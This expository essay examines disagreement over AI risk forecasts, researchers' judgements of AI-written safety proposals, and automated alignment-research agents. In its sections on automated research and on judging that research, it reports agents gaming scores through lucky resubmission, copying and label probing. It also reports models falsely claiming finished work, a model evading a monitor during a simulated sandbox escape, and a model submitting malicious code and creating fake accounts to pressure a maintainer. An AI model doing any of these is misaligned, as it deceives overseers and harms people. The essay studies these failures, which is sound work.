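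The camps' best questions had little in common. The concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research and war, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technology, AI interference in elections, and developers shutting down a system that had sought power. Some popular topics scored zero for the typical member of both camps, including faster economic growth in the United States and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Individual participants did have cruxes, but mostly different ones from their opponents. Each participant's own best question was worth about 5% as much as an oracle to the median concerned participant and nearly 10% as much to the median sceptic.

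Among questions resolving before 2030, the highest-scoring one for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were not planning to follow the crowd, but treated such a change as a sign of new evidence. If researchers you trust halve their estimates, they have probably seen something important. But this trust did not extend to the other camp. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own estimates at all, and one explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him. The researchers will most likely not halve their estimates, which would make the concerned camp more worried, so the question should widen the disagreement between the two camps.

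The question about a solution to alignment has a similar weakness. A panel chosen by the concerned camp would decide whether a solution existed. If it said yes, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. A test between rivals only works if both accept the judge. Both sides accepted the arbiters in the psychology experiments before the work began, but a panel picked by one side would still have to gain the other side's acceptance.

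No single question explained more than a small part of the gap between typical opponents. The institute did not ask how people would react if several events happened together, so nobody knows how much of the gap the cruxes explain together.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps were closer on what AI will eventually be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They differed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, with three sceptics answering never.

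Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last problems have taken the longest to solve. Machines might also be slow to gain the physical abilities they would need to have power in the real world. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, collective decisions or something else. The median concerned forecaster gave this a 4% chance.

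One participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The table shows the median chance that at least one of them would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
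| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the two groups' totals are 40% and 30%, and a 200-fold disagreement nearly disappears. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the dispute is about timing. However, the wider set combines extinction with much milder harms, so two people can give the same total while expecting very different outcomes. On whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were still 12% and 0.02%. The groups also disagreed about disasters that some people might survive. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

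The two camps also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Participants across both camps were almost evenly split on how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe: ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Those who thought it would lower the risk said it would show that people could control very capable systems. The question was still worth about 9% of an oracle to the median member of the concerned camp, more than any crux that ran to 2030. But learning the answer should widen the gap between typical members of the two camps by about 5%.

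The difference in probabilities may matter less for policy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same response. People with very different estimates of AI risk might therefore support the same precautions, whereas in the dispute over implicit bias, people with the same estimate could recommend opposite policies because they set different standards of proof.

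### Who has to prove what

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought a sudden end to humanity needed special proof, because humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it more extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, since many large animals died out when humans arrived.

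Each camp also broke the future into steps that suited its starting point. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. One of the concerned participants described the two habits as assuming success by default and assuming failure by default. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and no event before 2030 will show which list of steps is right.

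Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview, in which concerned participants are more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and sceptics prefer to start from how often similar things have happened. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. Another pointed out that the difference counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading. The project collected forecasts only about AI, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

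Commenters also questioned whether the sceptics' habit deserved more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions that resolved within months, and several of the concerned participants had strong records on short-term questions too.

### Ambiguous questions and other limits

A crux can only settle something if both sides agree afterwards on what happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong was unsure what the best crux required. It requires an AI system to be able to avoid being deactivated "in the wild". That could mean paying several cloud companies to run copies of itself, so that another starts whenever one goes down. It could also mean breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. An evaluator might find the first ability years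 before the second, and the two camps could then disagree about whether the crux had come true.

One commenter thought the definition in the central question covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI systems taking control. In most of his scenarios, the economy grows rapidly and many people stay alive, but humans permanently lose power over their future. The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find wording that would make it clear whether the event had occurred. Its concerned advisers had thought the narrower version would cover enough. The institute also admitted that its question about AI replacing humans as the main force was "highly imperfect", since a world where people willingly follow good advice from AI might count.

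The vaguer events were closer to what many participants feared but harder to judge than the precise ones. Rosenberg and colleagues found that wording may have spoiled some cruxes altogether. Both camps thought instrumental convergence mattered, but the median score for a question about published demonstrations of it was zero in each camp. One participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and another said the result depended entirely on who was judging.

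The conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret. When a forecaster is asked how she would view the risk if governments adopted strict rules, she might consider only the effect of the rules, or she might reason that governments would act only if something frightening had happened. Most participants seem to have reasoned in the second way, so their answers don't show which policies they think would help.

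Some answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing growing numbers of people, their median forecast if such events happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, below their starting forecast. Members of the same camp had also said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to take an interest. The scoring system relies on people revising their beliefs as they say they will, and this small check suggests that they may not.

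Rosenberg and colleagues list other limits. They know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades, and little is known about how accurate conditional forecasts are. With only 11 people in each camp, they could not reliably rank most of the cruxes, although the rankings of the top few were more reliable. They also suggest that they may have missed the best questions, and have published a calculator that others can use to look for better ones.

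### Where the questions stand in late 2026

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but there is already some evidence of the forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give no reason to prefer one group's view of 2100.

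Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One crux in the 2023 project was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median forecast was 10% among the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. AI has now done this in any ordinary sense.

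According to their own answers, this should hardly matter to either camp. The median concerned participant had said that such a success would leave the risk at 20%, and the median sceptic had said 0.12%. Asking them again would be useful, because an event can seem more significant after it happens than it did as one item in a list of 33.

The crux about evaluators is still open. No evaluator appears to have found all three abilities outside a controlled setting. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This is relevant to avoiding shutdown, but the question requires much more than a simulated escape on instruction.

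One of the sceptics' best cruxes has come closer to being tested. It requires a developer to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system has sought power through behaviour such as hacking or manipulating people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. That looks like the listed behaviour, but Anthropic does not appear to have destroyed or permanently disabled the model because of it, so the crux has probably not come true. A sceptic who had promised to change her mind about power-seeking could reasonably say that the agreed event has not occurred. A concerned opponent could answer that the behaviour is what matters and that the shutdown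 was only a way of detecting it.

By the end of 2030, the institute will know which camp predicted the decade better. It has not settled how much a good forecast for 2030 should increase trust in the same person's forecast for 2100.

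## How safety researchers judge AI-written research today

A research proposal often can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast about 2030 eventually can. Most proposals are never carried out, and experts can disagree about what even a finished study proves. The usual measure of such work is therefore other researchers' opinions. These are of little use if the researchers rarely agree, though agreement would not show that they were right. While building TASTE, a test of whether AI models can judge AI-written safety proposals, Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers agree.

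### Ten raters and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues recruited ten empirical safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, through the MATS fellowship and Constellation, a research centre. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It started from 93 project ideas that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The model worked backwards from these ideas to questions that could have prompted them. It then wrote 80 proposals for each question, which several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut to three. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals.

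For each question, four raters gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. A shared rubric defined 1 as a typical idea from a language model, 3 as something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 as the work of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed their differences for about 12 minutes per question. Afterwards, each rater could revise their own scores.

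Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one rater's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two raters in the other pair, leaving out ties. The first rater had not discussed the proposals with those two, so any agreement could not be the result of partners persuading each other. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

### What discussion changed

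The table shows how often raters agreed, by the confidence of the rater whose preference Baig and colleagues were checking.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after, and neither figure is distinguishable from chance. The paper's headline result is a rise from 53% to 68%, which it attributes to discussion combined with a filter for confidence. However, the 53% covers all judgments, while the 68% covers only the strongly confident ones, which made up 58 of the 285 comparisons after discussion.

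So discussion did not bring the group closer together. It may have made confidence more informative, since a rater who still feels sure after hearing a colleague's objections probably has better reasons. But the rise in agreement among confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, is only about one standard error even if the comparisons are treated as independent, and they overlap heavily. All seven raters who gave strongly confident judgments after discussion had higher agreement on those than on their first judgments overall, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that rater's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

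If a company wants to get better training data by having its raters talk before they score, this evidence suggests it would also have to discard about four fifths of the revised judgments.

In another comparison, raters chose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings, and preferred each kind about half the time. The raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would if they chose at random, so the even split doesn't establish that the two kinds were equally good. The team also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship in December 2025 without telling the selectors, who didn't notice. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

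### How the benchmark reaches 77%

Baig and colleagues estimate that expert researchers would score 77% on the finished benchmark, which contains only pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. A pair qualified only if one rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference counts as the correct answer. Four raters comparing three proposals for each of 45 questions could have made up to 540 judgments, and only 19 met both conditions.

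To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions, using the scores a single rater had given them. This brought the total to 166, but one proposal appeared in 40 of the pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Often no other rater had scored both proposals in such a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues took one outside rater's score for the first proposal and another's for the second, and checked whether the difference favored the same proposal as the original rater had. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Removing the surplus pairs in other ways gave results from 70% to 82%.

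Selection alone can produce a figure like this. Suppose raters agree 80% of the time on one pair in ten and toss coins over the rest. Their overall agreement is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%.

Keeping only the clear tenth gives 80%, though nobody agrees more than before. The 77% is a fair target for a model judging the same pairs, but it is weak evidence of how well researchers would agree on the next proposal an AI system writes. The correct answers also come from few people, with two raters supplying 65 of the 92.

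Of the 19 models in the standard test, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The others scored between 41% and 59%, which is not clearly different from chance. When the team added examples of the raters' earlier judgments, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached 66%. However, models given these examples often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques a particular rater liked.

Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. They tended to pick the one that answered it better, although the rubric told them to judge the ideas themselves. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on these pairs, though there were only 18 of them. The models also differed from the raters in what they valued. When asked which proposal in each pair was newer, leading models tended to name the one the raters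 had preferred, but these answers had little connection with which proposal the models had chosen as better.

### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the raters had different expectations about facts, such as whether a training technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In 17%, a rater had misread the proposal, and in 9%, a rater did not know about earlier work. Confusing text caused 6% of the disagreements, and doubt about how well a proposal answered the question caused 5%. The rest had other causes.

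The paper says that discussion helped resolve some of these causes, but doesn't give a count for each. A colleague can presumably correct a misreading or point out an earlier paper within minutes, and those two causes make up about a quarter of the total. But twelve minutes of discussion will rarely settle whether a technique generalises, and people may keep their priors however long they talk. In one discussion the paper summarises, a rater liked a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They listened to each other, but their rankings stayed essentially the same.

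### Disagreement within one school

All ten raters belonged to one broad school, the researchers who experiment on current models. Baig and colleagues told them to grade as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship, and sent anyone unfamiliar with that kind of work to Anthropic's alignment blog. The top score was for ideas that would make a good post on that blog. One selection step also favoured proposals that resembled the fellowship's existing projects. TASTE therefore does not measure disagreement between schools, and its raters disagreed with each other this much even though they shared a rubric and had similar training.

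Careless or hasty judging pushes agreement towards 50% whether or not the judges belong to the same school, and agreement falls well below 50% only if the judges have opposite tastes. Rival schools therefore wouldn't necessarily agree even less. Suppose experimenters agreed with one another 75% of the time, theorists did the same, and the two groups agreed with each other only 40% of the time. That would be good evidence that the groups have different standards. But if each group agreed internally only 53% of the time, agreement near 50% between the groups would be almost no evidence either way. Comparing schools therefore requires raters who reliably agree with others in their own school.

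### Research with a fixed score

Some alignment research needs no raters, because a computer can score the result. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine AI agents such a problem. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had to train a strong model to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The only labels they could use for training came from a weaker model, much as GPT-2 had supervised GPT-4 in the earlier experiment.

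The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct answers 80%, and a student trained with the new method 75%, the score is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven, because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and the two researchers didn't develop methods of their own. Even so, the agents clearly made progress on the task as defined.

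The team then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced no significant improvement. The announcement describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best, and it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the team may never have tested the best method at that scale.

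The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to check whether they worked, although the task was to learn from the teacher's labels. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others found correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

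Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks, but none of them had predicted these. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Some tricks also worked on the harder questions meant to test whether a method generalised, because those questions contained the same patterns.

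Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't undermine the 0.97 result. But they show that an automated researcher can try hundreds of ways to satisfy a criterion, whereas in the psychology experiments Kahneman and Hertwig could each propose only one more study after the first. An agreed criterion that works for two people may have gaps that are exposed only by so many attempts.

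### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to ten alignment failures and made gaming harder. The agents handed over a trained model and never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read their code before each run, and they had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result that the method closed. The team combined these shares with a geometric mean, which punishes a method that neglects one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

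(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception, and only 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always worked in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to get another to behave badly over several turns. The check for lost abilities was looser. All ten trained models became worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, but all passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise.

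How the agents compare with human researchers depends on whether one looks at average or best ideas. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap for deception, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea came much closer, but the agents' best method still outperformed it by 20%. Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which made no measurable difference.

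They then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But here the agents were optimising the Petri audit itself, so it was no longer an independent check.

A second monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. The team did not report any of the 39 as winners. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that this may not work for future models.

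### What the run logs show

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has looked more closely at how such agents behave during a run. Its alignment team runs four to six Claude agents, usually for about 16 hours, and posts their scores on a leaderboard. Partway through, the researchers copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what it is trying to do. The copies have often answered frankly, though they could lie.

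In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to benefit from random variation in the score.

In another run, the agents looked for ways to plant hidden behaviour in a model so that it survived later training. After reaching the top score almost at once, they invented harder tests for themselves and produced what the team considers its best results. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. But the agents' reports became so hard to read that the researchers struggled to check the work.

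The agents did worst on the fuzziest task, gathering evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community. A language model graded each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a high grade by chance. The team admits that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this. A second attempt looked just as bad to the researcher, who dismissed it, but according to the logs some agents had done real research for part of the time.

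In these runs, people who relied on the scores and a general impression sometimes overrated the work and sometimes underrated it. Three case studies cannot show how common this is.

### When the original authors grade the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the way researchers normally judge a finished project than a fixed score or a six-minute reading is. They took two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

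One question concerned safety and came from a project at the UK AI Security Institute. It was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few warning signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both stopped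 with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw many of the same failures.

The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for comments. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were bad. The near-chance scores on TASTE are a reason for caution, although rejecting a plainly weak paper is easier than identifying the weaker of two decent proposals.

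Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them. This may be partly because the agents had no leaderboard to climb, but the tasks also differed in many other ways from those at Anthropic and Arcadia Impact.

Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen. Seven of eleven also wrongly expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

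The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions themselves, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Ordinary blind review would remove some of these problems but introduce others. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

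Some leaders of the project are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and they acknowledge that their doubts could have influenced the study's design and their interpretation of the results. They invite adversarial collaborations on the follow-up studies. An opponent who expects faster progress could insist, for example, that reviewers grade papers without knowing whether agents or people wrote them.

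## Could alignment schools agree on criteria in advance?

If Kirgis and colleagues find an opponent for their follow-up studies, the two sides will have to agree on how to grade what the agents write. No grading scheme will help much if people can't recognise good alignment research, and researchers disagree about whether people can.

### Can people judge this research?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are pessimistic about a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to make the next generation safe. At each step, someone has to estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work, they could produce a convincing estimate that is badly wrong, because it rests on judgements that people tend to get wrong too.

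Human researchers have persisted in such mistakes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. In alignment, a company that trusts an overly optimistic estimate may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

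Errors by AI agents may also be harder to catch than human ones. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file something like "scheming test", which would warn the model being tested. Agents write more than people can read carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

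Agents with the same training are also likely to repeat one another's errors, so ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In the project by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic technique, which came from a 2023 paper.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about some kinds of research than others. He distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can check a textbook on string theory by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it, and most people do some of both. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, though a superintelligent suspect could. Reviewers can usually assume that a human colleague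 was trying to get the right answer. They know less about an AI system's aims, so they depend more on the paper itself.

How far they can depend on it varies with the kind of work. Carlsmith describes three kinds. In "number go up" work, success means improving a measured score. In "normal science", which includes most experiments on current models, people interpret results and test their interpretations with more experiments. They have a good record of telling strong work from weak in this kind of research. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasting the far future and parts of alignment theory, people can only think and argue, and their record is much poorer. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could test.

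Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. His plan only requires AIs to match the best human experts. But experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so he has to ask whose idea of top-level research the AIs should match.

Others expect judging to be easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. The rule has exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

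Leike, who works at Anthropic, makes a more practical case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. In other areas, he suggests they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and keep refining it until it is hard to cheat. Decisions that need research taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating everything else would help a great deal. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them.

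A reader of Leike's essay replied that fuzzy judgement can't be checked as a separate step, because an agent that writes code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Small errors can therefore enter anywhere. The reader added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few closely related ones, lacks this variety.

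The trials so far fit Carlsmith's division, since agents did well when a computer could score the result and badly on open-ended questions. The trials don't show whether people will be able to judge stronger papers, because the papers Kirgis's reviewers rejected were plainly weak. Leike's proposal also leaves open who writes the rubric. If one school writes it, the agents will learn to exploit whatever that school overlooks. The reader's point about variety is therefore a reason for rival schools to write the rubric together.

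### The nearest precedent

No group of rival alignment schools appears to have published joint criteria for judging research, whether by people or by AI. The closest precedent is a joint statement on the pace of AI progress, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025. *AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity did. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted the statement after talking to both essays' authors, and they revised it until everyone was satisfied.

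They agreed on eleven points. One is that alignment remains unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The project had begun as a search for disagreements. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Carlini and at least one member of each camp looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The camps disagree greatly about the long run but expect much the same from the next few years. When they published the statement, they were still working on measurements that would show early which of the two futures they predicted was coming.

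Alignment schools could have the same problem. A theorist who expects dangerous properties to appear only in far more capable systems may make the same predictions about today's models as someone who experiments on those models. The schools have to work out what kind of disagreement they have before they can choose a test.

### What the schools disagree about

An ordinary adversarial collaboration suits researchers who disagree about what a follow-up experiment would show. For example, Chen and colleagues reported a way to make models more honest, but they did not test whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks. One researcher could predict that they do and another that they don't, and a neutral team could run the experiment.

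The two might instead agree on every result but disagree about whether the honesty test is much evidence of alignment. Experiments could also help with some of this. Leike reports that Anthropic's automated audits found far less misbehaviour in its late-2025 models than in those from that spring. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, but his team examined their internals to estimate how much this affected the results, and concluded that it explained little of the improvement. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 study of whether models are becoming aligned or only better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. The study found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their released models makes those models seek reward more. Both findings could be true, and researchers could learn more by changing what a model believes about its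 grader and watching whether its behaviour changes.

Experiments can't settle the rest, because nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over and see what it does. Carlsmith argues that earlier evidence still counts, just as someone who knows a friend well can be confident that he won't stab them, even before handing him a knife. A critic could answer that people have long experience of friends with knives but none of AI systems with a chance to take over, and that such a chance may be what changes a system's behaviour. McQueen and Müller's template suits this argument. An advocate would defend the claim that certain test results are evidence about far more capable systems, a critic would learn to defend it before attacking it, and both would publish what they concede. The template also suits a dispute about what should count as deception.

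Neither method suits a disagreement about whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Carlsmith observes that some people consider conceptual research "basically the only kind that matters" in alignment, while others consider it nearly irrelevant. Suppose a training method is worth 10 points if it also works on dangerous future systems and nothing if it doesn't, while a better definition of deception is worth 4 points either way. Someone who thinks the method has a 70% chance of working on those systems values it at 7 points and would fund it first. Someone who puts the chance at 20% values it at 2 points and would fund the definition first. They could agree about every experiment anyone can run today and still rank the two projects differently.

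Choosing the points also takes judgement, and the right choice depends on what everyone else is working on. Bowkis and colleagues count this steering of research as another hard fuzzy task, since someone has to decide whether the field is broad enough. Rival schools can forecast some relevant events, as the two camps on AI risk did, and publish a list of what they still dispute. But they should keep the question of what the field should work on out of their ratings of a particular paper. Otherwise, a school could mark down a sound result because it would have preferred a different project.

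### An invented agreement

In this invented example, three schools expect AI systems to write many papers claiming that some training method reduces deception. Before seeing any of these papers, the schools agree on how to rate one that reports at least halving deception on a public benchmark. Each school will give the paper a mark from 0 to 10 for how much the method would help prevent deception in future systems.

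The experimenters, who study current models, start at 6. They would raise their mark if the improvement lasted through further training and appeared in realistic work. The interpretability researchers start at 4, because they suspect that such methods often teach a model to recognise tests. They would raise their mark if the model were equally honest in situations that didn't look like tests. The theorists start at 2. They would give only a little weight to results from current models, and more to a good argument that the method would still work on a system able to predict its trainers' checks.

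A neutral team of engineers will run the follow-up. They will take two copies of the same model, train one with the paper's method and give the other an equal amount of unrelated training. Both copies will then get the same further training on office work. Each will be given 400 tasks that look like tests and 400 that look like ordinary work, all of them easier to finish with a lie. People who haven't read the paper will write the tasks, and judges who don't know which copy they are reading will count the lies. On each set of tasks, the method passes if it removes at least half of the lies and fails if it removes less than a quarter.

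All this relies on the auxiliary assumption that the models can't tell the ordinary-looking tasks from real work. To check this, the team mixes these tasks with records of real work and asks other copies of each model to pick out the tests. If they do clearly better than chance, the result doesn't count. A model might hide its suspicions, so each school also records beforehand how much it trusts this check.

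The table adapts Chis-Ciure's format for recording what each outcome would mean, and adds the mark that each school would give.

| Outcome | Would support | Would count against | Experimenters (now 6) | Interpretability (now 4) | Theorists (now 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on both sets | the claim that the method reduces deception outside tests | the suspicion that the model only learned to recognise tests | 8 | 8 | 3 |
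| Passes on test-like tasks, fails on ordinary-looking ones | that suspicion | the claim about deception outside tests | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fails on test-like tasks | nothing | the claim that the benchmark result carries over to new tasks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anything else, or the check fails | nothing | nothing | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The interpretability researchers give their lowest mark to a method that works only in tests. They consider it worse than a method that fails everywhere, because it would make later tests less trustworthy.

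Each school also writes down how likely it thinks the first three outcomes are, assuming that one of them occurs. The experimenters say 60%, 20% and 20%. As with the forecasts of AI risk, their mark today should equal the weighted average of their possible future marks:

0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.

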